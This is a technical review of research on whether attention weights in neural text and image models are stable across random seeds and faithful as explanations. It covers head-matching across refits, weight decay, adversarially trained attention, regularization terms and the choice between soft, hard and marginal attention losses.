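Taking the best match raises the score. If similarities between unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a single comparison would average 0.50, but the best of 8 would average 0.66 and the best of 16 would average 0.68. Bali and colleagues acknowledge this effect when they let a head match heads in any layer of the other model, which raises the scores slightly. The procedure also lets several anchor heads match the same head, so the score may not reveal that a refit lacks a counterpart for one of them.

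The first token probably inflates the score too. In a decoder-only model, the first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same weight there. That shared weight accounts for all of head B's similarity of 1/3 in the invented example. Trained transformers also often have an attention sink, a token that draws much of the attention but contributes little content, and this is often the first token. If two heads each put 0.6 of their weight on the first token and 0.4 on tokens they do not share, their similarity at those positions would be about 0.69. The settings that Bali and colleagues list add a beginning-of-text token by default, which could serve as a sink. This is an inference from how the score works, and recomputing the scores without the first token would test it.

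Scores may also be high because the heads within a layer are similar. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours in the same model, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer do nearly the same thing, any of them will closely match any head in a similar layer. A useful baseline would be the best match between a head and the other heads in its own model. Without it, we can't tell whether part of the drop from 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5 reflects more varied heads in the middle layers.

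These three effects all raise the score, so the true similarity is, if anything, lower. They therefore do not undermine the finding that many middle-layer heads lack a close copy in other refits. Comparisons between layers or configurations are less reliable because the size of each effect can differ between them.

Another weakness of the comparison with the residual stream is that it uses two different measures. The residual stream is the running total of vectors to which every layer adds its output, and Bali and colleagues conclude that it is much more stable than the heads that write to it. They scored it with centered kernel alignment, which checks whether two models have the same pattern of similarities among their internal vectors. Rotating all of one model's vectors together does not change this score. Cosine similarity between attention weights does not ignore rotation in this way,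 so a higher score for the residual stream does not by itself mean that it is more stable.

However, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the conclusion. Simple classifiers trained to read parts of speech, sentiment and other properties from language models' internal vectors gave similar results across seeds. Models may well represent the same information while using different heads to move it around.

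### Adam and AdamW

Some layers of the same model were more stable than others, and Bali and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which. Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. The correlation between query matrix size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Two-layer models can't be used to test the pattern, because two points always give a correlation of −1 or +1. Query matrix size cannot be the whole cause, since smaller keys can cancel its effect on the attention weights.

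The correlation led them to test weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step. For a parameter θ, the AdamW optimizer makes the update

θ ← θ − ηu − ηλθ

where η is the learning rate, u is the step that the Adam optimizer would take from the gradients, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Bali and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for AdamW and no weight decay for Adam, so they were really comparing training with and without weight decay.

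AdamW clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, but the gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The middle layers were still the least stable, though the gap between them and the most stable layers narrowed. Perplexity on held-out text was usually almost the same with either optimizer.

The 8-layer result isolates the optimizer's effect better than the GPT-2-small result, because the smaller models used a learning rate of 0.0001 with both Adam and AdamW. For GPT-2-small, the learning rate was 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so either the learning rate or the weight decay could have caused the difference. There were also only five refits of each version of GPT-2-small.

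The update rule suggests that weight decay could make the seed matter less by shrinking the parameters' initial values, which the seed determines. With these settings, each step removes a hundred-thousandth of every parameter. Training on two billion tokens, in batches of five texts of 1,024 tokens, takes about 390,000 steps. Over that time, decay alone would reduce an initial value to about 2% of its size. Strong gradients would move some parameters away from their initial values even without decay, but parameters that barely affect the loss would lose most of their dependence on those values through decay.

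A less interesting explanation is that weight decay makes attention flatter. Smaller query and key matrices produce smaller scores, so the softmax spreads the weight more evenly. Flat distributions have a high cosine similarity even when they favour different tokens. For example, the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) have a similarity of 0.97, but (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a similarity of zero. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which is compatible with either explanation. Comparing how evenly the two sets of models spread their attention would help distinguish the two explanations.

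In either case, changing the optimizer settings changed the attention weights without much change in how well the models predicted text. This is direct evidence that the data, architecture and loss do not determine the weights on their own. Madhyastha and Jain changed the optimizer to reduce variation in accuracy between seeds. At the end of each epoch, or pass through the training data, they replaced the model's parameters with a running average over all the steps so far. This cut the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average. For the convolutional classifiers on the diabetes records, it fell from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, though average accuracy also fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. But more consistent accuracy doesn't guarantee more consistent attention, since two models can be right equally often for different reasons.

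### Similar heads in different places

All of these comparisons use finished models. The Pythia language models can also be compared during training, because their developers released copies saved at 154 points in each run. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial parameters and how the documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences, so differences between these runs cannot be attributed to initialization alone.

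Models trained with different seeds also often chose different answers to the same multiple-choice question, although their overall accuracy was similar, apart from two unstable runs of the largest model. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. So attention and outputs can both differ between these refits, unlike in the experiments where researchers held the predictions nearly fixed.

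Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. For a text of n tokens, the score of a head is

R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the weight that token i gives to the token before it. In each model, he followed the highest score of any head. It began to rise steeply at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, whatever the seed. The training step alone explained 95% of the variation in this highest score across all sizes and seeds.

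The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott describes the heads as systematic in when they appear but not in where. His timing measurements are fairly coarse because most of the 16 saved copies he examined come from the first 1,000 steps and few from the remaining 142,000.

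Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for heads that seem to help with ambiguous words. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" and measured the attention from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. In nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head where it was strongest was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

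This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two studies may have picked out some of the same heads. In "marinated lamb", the informative word is also the previous word. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the standard version of the model attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Switching off these heads reduced that version's ability to tell the meanings apart, but they did not repeat this test on the other seeds.

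### The kind of head or the particular head

Training reliably produces a head that attends to the previous token, but its layer can vary, and its number within the layer is arbitrary. Knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one, so gradient descent should develop a previous-token head early. The loss doesn't depend on whether that is head 2 or head 3, and it probably depends little on whether the head is in layer 3 or layer 4.

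"Layer 3, head 2 attends to the previous token" is a claim about one trained model, and extending it to the architecture requires checking other seeds. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models develop during training, points out that most work on circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) still examines a single model, often at a single point in training. Its main example of a better-supported finding is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers have seen such heads form in many models, at about the time the models become better at using their context.

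These successes do not show that every kind of head is stable. Previous-token and induction heads perform simple functions that are useful for almost any text, and researchers selected them partly for that reason. Many of the middle-layer heads that Bali and colleagues studied cannot be described so simply. When they allowed heads to match across layers, most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth and the scores rose only slightly, so the low stability of the middle layers is not mainly due to the same heads appearing in different layers. Different refits may well divide the same work among their heads differently, so that some kinds of head exist in one model and not in another.

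## Retraining with an extra term that acts on attention

An extra term in the loss can move a classifier's attention much further than a new seed usually does, with almost no change in its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed this by training new models to copy a base model's predictions while keeping their attention weights different from the base model's. Other researchers have instead added terms to make attention a better guide to what a model relies on.

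### Training an adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter's new model, the adversary, is an LSTM classifier with the same architecture as the base model. It computes its attention weights with its own trained parameters, so nobody can object that the weights come from outside the model. If ŷ and α are the base model's predictions and attention weights for a text, and ŷ′ and α′ are the adversary's, the loss for that text is

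L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL[α′‖α]

The first term pulls the adversary's predictions towards the base model's. The loss does not use the true labels. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the adversary for distance from the base model's attention.

The values of λ are tiny because the Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit. If the adversary puts all its weight on a word to which the base model gives a weight of 0.00001, the divergence is −ln 0.00001, or 11.5. With λ at 0.001, the reward offsets a change of 0.0115 in the predicted probability. In the invented review "truly moving film", swapping the weights of "truly" and "moving" gives a divergence of only 1.16, which offsets a change of about 0.001. The loss therefore favours putting weight on words to which the base model gives almost none, and long texts have many of these.

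On the IMDb film reviews, raising λ had the following effect:

| λ | F1 | TVD from base | JSD from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0007 | 0.902 | 0.015 | 0.309 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

With λ at 0.0008, the adversary's attention was more than nine times as far from the base model's as it was with no reward, but the TVD between their predictions rose only from 0.011 to 0.014. Most of the 0.014 comes from imperfect copying, which occurs even without the reward. F1 fell by about 2 points only once the adversary's attention had almost no overlap with the base model's.

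For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter picked out the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD of at least 0.4:

| Dataset | Base F1 | λ | Adversary F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

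Choosing the best score on the test set flatters the adversaries a little, but the neighbouring values of λ gave similar F1 scores.

For the SST sentences, unlike the other texts, the JSD jumped from 0.150 to 0.514 when λ rose by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525. Raising λ further to 1 increased the JSD only to 0.624, with an F1 of 0.819. This looks more like two separate solutions that training can reach than a gradual trade-off, although chance may also play a part because there is only one result per setting.

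On the hospital records, predictions got worse when attention moved nearly as far as it could. With λ at 0.005, the JSD was close to its maximum, and F1 fell to 0.645 for diabetes and 0.875 for anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted TVD against JSD. A convex curve means that attention can move a long way before the predictions suffer, while a concave one means that they suffer early. Most of the curves were convex, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept as support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. The curve was nearly concave for patients with diabetes, the same group for which Jain and Wallace's per-example search had failed to find very different weights.

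### Equal weights and borrowed weights

Attention may be free to change because the classifier hardly depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by training the LSTM with equal weights on all words, and their results support it for some of the datasets. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the 20 Newsgroups posts. F1 fell more on the hospital records. The most extreme adversaries for diabetes and anemia scored below the equal-weight models, so forcing attention away from the base model's weights was worse there than having no learned attention.

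If the LSTM performs almost as well with equal weights, it doesn't need learned attention, but the learned weights might still indicate which words are useful. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a much simpler network. It passes each word through one hidden layer separately, without any information about the neighbouring words. It then averages the results with weights that come from outside and stay fixed during training and testing. They compared equal weights, weights that the simple network learned for itself, the base LSTM's attention, and an adversary's attention.

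| F1 on the positive class | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the base LSTM's weights than with its own on all four datasets, and on IMDb it matched the full LSTM. This is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, because arbitrary weights would not help a different network that has no access to the LSTM's hidden states. The evidence is much weaker on SST, where the base weights beat equal weights by only about one point.

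The LSTM reads the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights bring some context into a network that otherwise has none. If the LSTM has detected that a review is positive, it could put its weight on the positive words, and the simple network would do well partly because the weights carry information about the answer. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from Wiegreffe and Pinter's interpretation, which is that the weights measure the importance of words independently of the model.

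The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. On SST, their F1 of 0.592 is below the 0.666 from calling every sentence positive. The loss function explains much of this, since it rewards the adversary for attending to words that the base model ignores. If the base model attends to useful words, the adversary will tend to avoid them. Its failure as a guide therefore doesn't show that every alternative attention map would fail. A map that picked out different but equally useful words would pass the test, but this loss doesn't steer training toward one.

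For this test, Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to 0.001 on all four datasets, higher than the 0.0002 to 0.0008 that gave the best-performing adversaries. This matters a good deal on diabetes, where the adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690, so its poor guidance may partly reflect a poorer model. It matters less on IMDb, where the adversary still had an F1 of 0.905 but its weights gave the simple network only 0.700.

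The gap between those two IMDb scores shows that the guide test measures whether the weights pick out informative words, not whether they are faithful to the model that produced them. An LSTM can carry information about "moving" into the hidden state at a neighbouring "and", so a large weight on "and" could accurately reflect how the adversary reached its prediction. The simple network cannot do this, so a large weight on "and" is useless in that network.

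Anemia was the exception, with an F1 of 0.932 for the adversary's weights and 0.931 for the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of these records are positive, and that positive records tend to contain a few words that strongly indicate their class and are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the base model's, with a JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That difference is small, so it probably explains only part of the result. Equal weights already gave an F1 of 0.873 on anemia, so guiding the model with other weights had less room to raise or lower the score.

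### What copying the base model rules out

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, object that the adversary's loss makes it copy the base model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. A model trained to make the same mistakes will probably rely on the same patterns in the data, and so have similar attention. They think this severely limits the search for different attention weights. If they are right, Wiegreffe and Pinter's curves understate how far attention can differ between equally accurate models. One could check this by training the adversary on the true labels instead of the base model's predictions, while still rewarding it for attention that differs from the base model's.

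Their other objection is that a high JSD is hard to interpret without knowing which words would justify a label. An adversary that moves its weight from "brilliant" to "moving", a reasonable alternative, could have the same JSD as one that moves it to "by", which is not. The guide test partly answers this objection because it penalizes the move to "by".

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the adversarial training on seven classification datasets. Accuracy again stayed close to normal, and the JSD ranged from 0.194 on tweets about drug side effects to 0.664 on AG News. The AG News result fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that equal weights barely reduced performance on that dataset. The same λ did not always produce the same distance in the two studies. On SST, the JSD was 0.316, compared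 with 0.514 in the earlier study, and on IMDb it was 0.482, compared with 0.405. A single point on one of these curves is therefore only a rough measure of how far attention can move.

Wen and colleagues also tried to train adversaries for question answering and natural language inference, and report in one sentence, without figures, that the method did not produce different attention there. This agrees with earlier evidence that attention matters more in tasks with two texts. In question answering, the model often attends directly to the answer, so moving the weight away could lose the answer. But failing to find an adversary with different attention is weak evidence that none exists, especially since they don't detail the values of λ they tried.

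Their main experiment tested whether attention follows the hidden states that carry the most information about the model's output. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, pooled the states of each rank across all texts, and estimated how much information each pool carried about the output. They then compared attention rank with information using a weighted Kendall correlation, which is 1 when pools with more attention always carry more information. The average correlation was 0.92 for ordinary LSTMs with additive attention and only 0.02 to 0.09 lower for the adversaries.

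So the adversaries still attended to informative hidden states, even though the guide test suggests that the words at those positions were uninformative. Both results make sense if the LSTM moves information between positions, as Meister and colleagues inferred for their retrained models.

Wen and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether attention is arbitrary. They froze the hidden states of a trained model and trained a new attention layer on top of them. The correlation stayed the same or rose slightly on every dataset, so the new layer again gave more weight to the informative states. They also fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the model from scratch. The correlation then fell, by 0.16 on IMDb and by 1.23 on diabetes, which suggests that an LSTM does not always move information to the states with the most weight. This second result is hard to interpret,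 though, because they describe the fixed weights as a constant, and if that means equal weights, there was no ranking for the information to follow.

### Making predictions depend on the weights

Attention explains little if the hidden states are so similar that any weights would give the same prediction. Tutek and Šnajder tried to prevent this by keeping each hidden state close to the word at its position. Their "tying" term is

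L_tying = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²

where T is the number of words, hₜ is the hidden state at position t, xₜ is the vector that represents the word before the LSTM reads its context, and δ sets the strength of the term. As an alternative, they gave the model a second task of masked language modelling, in which it has to guess 15% of the words after the training program hides or replaces them. Neither term mentions the attention weights. Both change what the weights apply to.

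They then replaced the trained weights with equal or shuffled ones, without any retraining. These are averages over five runs with additive attention:

| Dataset | Extra term | F1 (%) | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | None | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 |
| SST | Tying | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 |
| SST | Masked words | 82.8 | −5.9 | −15.6 |
| IMDb | None | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 |
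| IMDb | Tying | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| IMDb | Masked words | 87.5 | −22.8 | −26.5 |

In Tutek and Šnajder's experiment, making the attention weights equal after training lowered the IMDb score by 10 points, even when the model was trained without an extra term. The drop was about 2 points in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, where the LSTM had equal weights throughout training and could adapt to them.

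Tying makes the model more sensitive to changes in attention because predictions from single hidden states differ more from word to word. Tutek and Šnajder calculated what the final layer would predict if all the weight were on one hidden state. In one SST example, most hidden states in the ordinary model gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, so it hardly mattered which ones got the weight. With tying, the probabilities for neutral words moved towards 50%. The average probability over single words fell from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST and from 0.625 to 0.533 on IMDb.

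The drops in F1 probably exaggerate how much the models came to depend on attention. With tying and dot-product attention, equal weights lowered F1 on the anemia records from 91.0 to zero because the model no longer recognized any positive cases. This can happen if many near-neutral words pull every prediction slightly below 50%, even when each probability has moved only moderately. The effect also varied with the number of LSTM layers. In a preliminary test with three layers, an IMDb model with tying lost only 7.6 points when given equal weights. Tutek and Šnajder warn that the method is not foolproof and note that they lacked data in which people had marked the relevant words.

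They also found that the attention weights depended on the model's starting values. With the defaults in PyTorch, a common software library, the dot-product attention in their classifiers always ended up uniform, leaving no pattern to interpret, whatever extra term they used. When they drew the query layer's starting values from a standard normal distribution, training produced uneven weights. They suspect that the default values were so small that the scores hardly differed.

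Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, penalized similarity between the hidden states directly. They measure it by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all of them:

conicity(H) = (1/n) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

L = L_pred + λ conicity(H)

where L_pred is the usual loss on the prediction. Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction. For n vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, it is 1/√n, which is 0.23 for the 19 words of an average SST sentence and 0.07 for the 179 words of an average IMDb review. Ordinary LSTMs had values of 0.68 and 0.69 on these datasets. The penalty lowered them to 0.20 and 0.08, so the hidden states became about as different as unrelated vectors.

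The penalty changed the attention maps considerably. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary model gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens. The penalty cut that share to 3.1%. Shuffling the weights now changed the predictions substantially. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to find, for each model, a short set of words from which that model could still predict the label. The share of attention on these words rose from 0.348 to 0.624 on SST and from 0.472 to 0.761 on IMDb, even though the sets had become shorter.

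The average correlation between attention and gradients also rose from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST and from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDb, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. When 15 computer science graduates compared attention maps, the majority preferred the new map in 72.3% of the Yelp examples and 62.2% of the SNLI ones. Their preferences are evidence that the new maps are more plausible, but the shuffling and word-set tests are better evidence that the maps are more faithful.

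The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks. Accuracy fell from 81.79% to 79.95% on SST and from 89.49% to 88.54% on IMDb. This made the new LSTM about as accurate on these two datasets as a network that reads each word separately, without context, which reached 80.05% and 88.29%. Its attention maps there may have become clearer because it now relied more on individual words. If so, the maps could accurately reflect how the new model works but show little about how an ordinary LSTM classifies the same reviews. On other tasks, the new LSTM clearly still used context. It beat the word-by-word network by 95.40% to 92.85% on Yelp reviews, by 92.90% to 87.88% on Amazon reviews, and by 100% to 42% on the simplest bAbI question-answering task.

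### Training with disturbed weights

Another approach is to disturb the attention during training so that the model learns to cope. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, adapted adversarial training, a method that adds the most harmful small disturbance to an input and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. They apply the disturbance r to the attention scores e, before the softmax:

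r = ε g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores

L_total = L(e) + λ L(e + r)

Here ε fixes the size of the disturbance, and λ is 1. In the invented review "truly moving film", which the model correctly classifies as positive, a disturbance of size 1 would lower the score of "moving" by 0.81 and raise those of "truly" and "film" by 0.29 and 0.52. The three words' weights, in order, would change from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to about 0.15, 0.36 and 0.50, so "film" would receive the most attention. The model is trained to predict the true label with both sets of weights. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, it is not rewarded for ending up with different weights.

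In a variant, Kitada and Iyatomi build the disturbance from the differences between the scores of the words in a text, scaled so that even small differences count. They compared both versions with ordinary training and with random disturbances. The correlations are between attention weights and the importance of words according to gradients:

| Training | SST F1 (%) | SST correlation | IMDb F1 (%) | IMDb correlation |
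|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.27 | 0.652 | 88.77 | 0.788 |
| Random disturbance | 81.90 | 0.531 | 89.79 | 0.628 |
| Most harmful disturbance | 81.72 | 0.852 | 90.00 | 0.819 |
| Variant with score differences | 82.20 | 0.876 | 90.21 | 0.861 |

Random disturbances raised F1 almost as much as harmful ones, but they lowered the correlation between attention and gradients on these and most of the other datasets. Two models can therefore improve by about the same amount while this correlation rises in one and falls in the other, so better predictions are not evidence that attention has become a better explanation.

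A higher correlation with gradients is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Kitada and Iyatomi noticed that training with the most harmful disturbance concentrated attention on a few words. Concentrating attention is a sensible defence because a disturbance of limited size cannot easily overturn a large gap between scores. But the gradient for each word passes partly through its attention weight, so concentrated attention tends to concentrate the gradients on the same words, which could by itself explain some of the higher correlation.

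The loss in *SEAT* combines three aims. The method looks for replacement weights w̃ that can stand in for the ordinary attention weights w:

L = D₁(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₂ L_top(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D₂(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ))

where y(w) is the prediction with weights w. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. The second keeps the weights of the top seven words similar. The third looks for the small change δ to the weights that alters the prediction most, and penalizes that alteration.

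This third term of the *SEAT* loss rewards predictions that stay the same when someone changes the attention weights, whereas Tutek and Šnajder and Mohankumar and colleagues wanted predictions to change. Rewarding stability may be reasonable for small changes, since an explanation shouldn't depend on the third decimal place of a weight. If predictions also stayed the same under large changes, the model would have the insensitivity that led Jain and Wallace to reject attention as an explanation.

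*SEAT* reports very large gains in stability. When the researchers replaced one word of an SST sentence with a close synonym, the attention of an ordinary BERT classifier changed by an average JSD of 0.315. With the new method, the JSD was 0.0000016, and F1 was 0.907, compared with 0.912 for the ordinary classifier. For retraining with new seeds, *SEAT* gives plots but no summary numbers. The plots show that attention varied less between seeds with the new method than with ordinary training on three of the four datasets.

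Such tiny changes are hard to reconcile with the aim of staying close to ordinary attention. If the ordinary weights for a sentence move by a JSD of 0.315 and the replacement weights hardly move, the two cannot match both before and after the change. Because the square root of the JSD obeys the triangle inequality, they must differ by a JSD of about 0.08 or more in at least one case. The order of the top words could still be similar, and the researchers report that the overlap reached 93% on SST. But weights that barely change in response to a new word may not reflect that particular sentence very closely. Many of the reported TVDs are also above 1, the maximum under the paper's own definition. They may be percentages, but without an explanation they are unsafe to use.

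### Supervised attention in newer models

Most of this work used small recurrent classifiers, so its figures do not carry over directly to current language models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) studies rationales, the words that support a label, and tests attention regularization on four transformers. Averaged over three runs, regularization improved performance on about half of the 14 tasks for each model: 6 for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. With only three runs per setting, some of these gains are uncertain. The extra term did not reliably make predictions on the same examples more stable across random seeds, although the researchers had expected it to reduce the differences between seeds.

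*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) belongs to a related line of work that aims for attention maps people find convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries show that an extra term can move attention away from the base model's choices with almost no effect on the predictions. Another term might therefore move attention towards words that people approve of, with equally little effect on what the model uses. Pruthi and colleagues also showed that developers can train attention to mislead a reader about what a model relies on.

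The experiments with more distinct hidden states suggest that an extra term can also bring attention closer to what the model uses. The evidence came from changing the attention weights and finding which words the model needed. The attention maps alone would not have shown whether attention had become more faithful or only more convincing.

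## Three standard losses for the same attention model

Developers can change where a model attends by changing how the loss uses the attention weights, without adding a term to it. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) trained the same pair of networks with each of three standard losses. The choice of loss affected how sharply the model attended and how often it attended to the right place.

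### Mixing coefficients or probabilities

The pair consists of a focus model and a classifier. An input comes in m segments, x₁ to xₘ, such as patches of an image. The focus model gives each segment a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights aⱼ. The classifier takes a vector the size of one segment and outputs a probability for each class. If p(x) is the probability that it gives to the true class when its input is x, the losses are

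L_soft = −ln p(Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ)

L_hard = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln p(xⱼ)

L_marginal = −ln Σⱼ aⱼ p(xⱼ)

Soft attention uses the weights as mixing coefficients to combine the segments into one vector, then classifies that vector. Every model discussed so far works this way, but with hidden states instead of raw segments.

Hard attention and the marginal likelihood assume that a single unknown segment produced the label, and they treat each weight as the probability that its segment was the one. The classifier therefore processes each segment separately. The hard loss is the average loss when the model picks one segment at random according to the weights. The marginal loss averages the label's probability over the segments before taking the logarithm, which gives the exact likelihood of the label under the single-segment assumption. By Jensen's inequality, the hard loss is never lower than the marginal loss. All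 three losses are equal if one segment has all the weight.

The trained models also compute their predictions differently. Soft attention classifies the blend, the marginal model averages the class probabilities over the segments, and the hard model classifies only the segment with the highest weight.

Soft attention is popular largely because it takes little compute. With 196 image patches, it runs the classifier once, while the marginal loss requires 196 runs. If a model chooses a patch for each word of a five-word caption, there are 196⁵ possible combinations. Developers can estimate the hard loss by sampling choices, but the marginal loss is harder to estimate this way.

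### How much each loss rewards sharper focus

Suppose that an input has two segments and two possible classes, and that the classifier is linear before its final logistic function. On its own, segment 1 gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and segment 2 gives it 0.3. Let a be the weight on segment 1 and 1 − a the weight on segment 2. The gradients of the three losses with respect to a are

soft: −(1 − p)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

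hard: −ln(p₁/p₂)

marginal: −(p₁ − p₂) / (ap₁ + (1 − a)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are 0.9 and 0.3, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the matching log-odds of 2.20 and −0.85, and p is the probability for the blend. At equal weights, the blend has log-odds of 0.67 and a probability of 0.66, so the soft gradient is −0.34 × 3.04, or −1.03. A more negative gradient is a stronger push towards segment 1.

| Loss | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.9, log-odds doubled |
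|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | −1.03 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Hard | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.85 |
| Marginal | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.92 |

At equal weights, the losses hardly differ. At a weight of 0.9, the soft loss pushes less than half as hard as before, because the blend already gives the right answer a probability of 0.87. The last column shows a more confident classifier, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.16 for the two segments. With this improved classifier, the soft loss pushes even less hard, but the other two losses push harder.

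Training updates the scores rather than the weights, and the softmax multiplies each gradient by a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as the weight a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Over that range, the gradient on the score shrinks by a factor of about 7 for soft attention, 4 for the marginal loss and 3 for hard attention.

### Mosaics with a known answer

To see whether such differences matter in practice, Vashisht and Ramaswamy built mosaics from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each mosaic had five segments. One, in a random position, showed a car, a plane or a bird, and this determined the label. The other four came from the remaining seven classes. The training data contained 10,000 labelled mosaics but did not show which segment determined the label. The researchers knew, so they could check the attention weights against the correct segment.

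Both networks were convolutional and kept the same architecture under every loss. For each test mosaic, the researchers recorded the weight on the true segment and the probability of the true class. The joint score below is the share of mosaics in which both were high, with a threshold of 0.8.

| Loss | Attention | Predictions | Joint score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Often undecided | Confident | 37.1% | 75.3% |
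| Hard | Confidently right or wrong | Often unsure | 37.8% | 63.3% |
| Marginal | Confident | Confident | 62.0% | 77.9% |

The models trained with the soft and marginal losses differed by less than 3 points in accuracy but by 25 points in the joint score. The hard and soft models had almost the same joint score, but for different reasons. The soft model often spread its attention weight over several segments and still classified the blend correctly, while the hard model seldom spread its weight but often put it on the wrong segment.

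The joint score measures whether a map is right about the task, and here the loss made a large difference to that. A map with a low joint score can still be faithful to what the classifier received. If a soft model gives the true segment a weight of 0.4, the classifier does receive a blend with that proportion. A hard model classifies only one segment, so its map correctly identifies the classifier's input even when that segment is irrelevant to the label.

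This comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than most, since the architecture and data stayed fixed and the correct focus was known. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, choosing 0.005 for hard attention and 0.01 for the other two. They also matched computing time, so a loss that needs more computation per update can get fewer updates. The accuracy figures reflect the different prediction rules as well as the training. The paper reports no spread over random seeds, so a gap of a point or two means little, but seed variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

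### Training the classifier with the focus held fixed

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then removed the focus model and set the weights by hand. The true segment x* always received a weight of α, and the other m − 1 segments shared the rest equally. Only the classifier learned. Substituting these weights into the definition of the hard loss gives

L_hard = −α ln p(x*) − ((1 − α)/(m − 1)) Σ ln p(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the irrelevant segments. Vashisht and Ramaswamy print a plus sign before the second term, which appears to be a slip. With a plus, the classifier could lower the loss without limit by giving the true class ever smaller probabilities on irrelevant segments.

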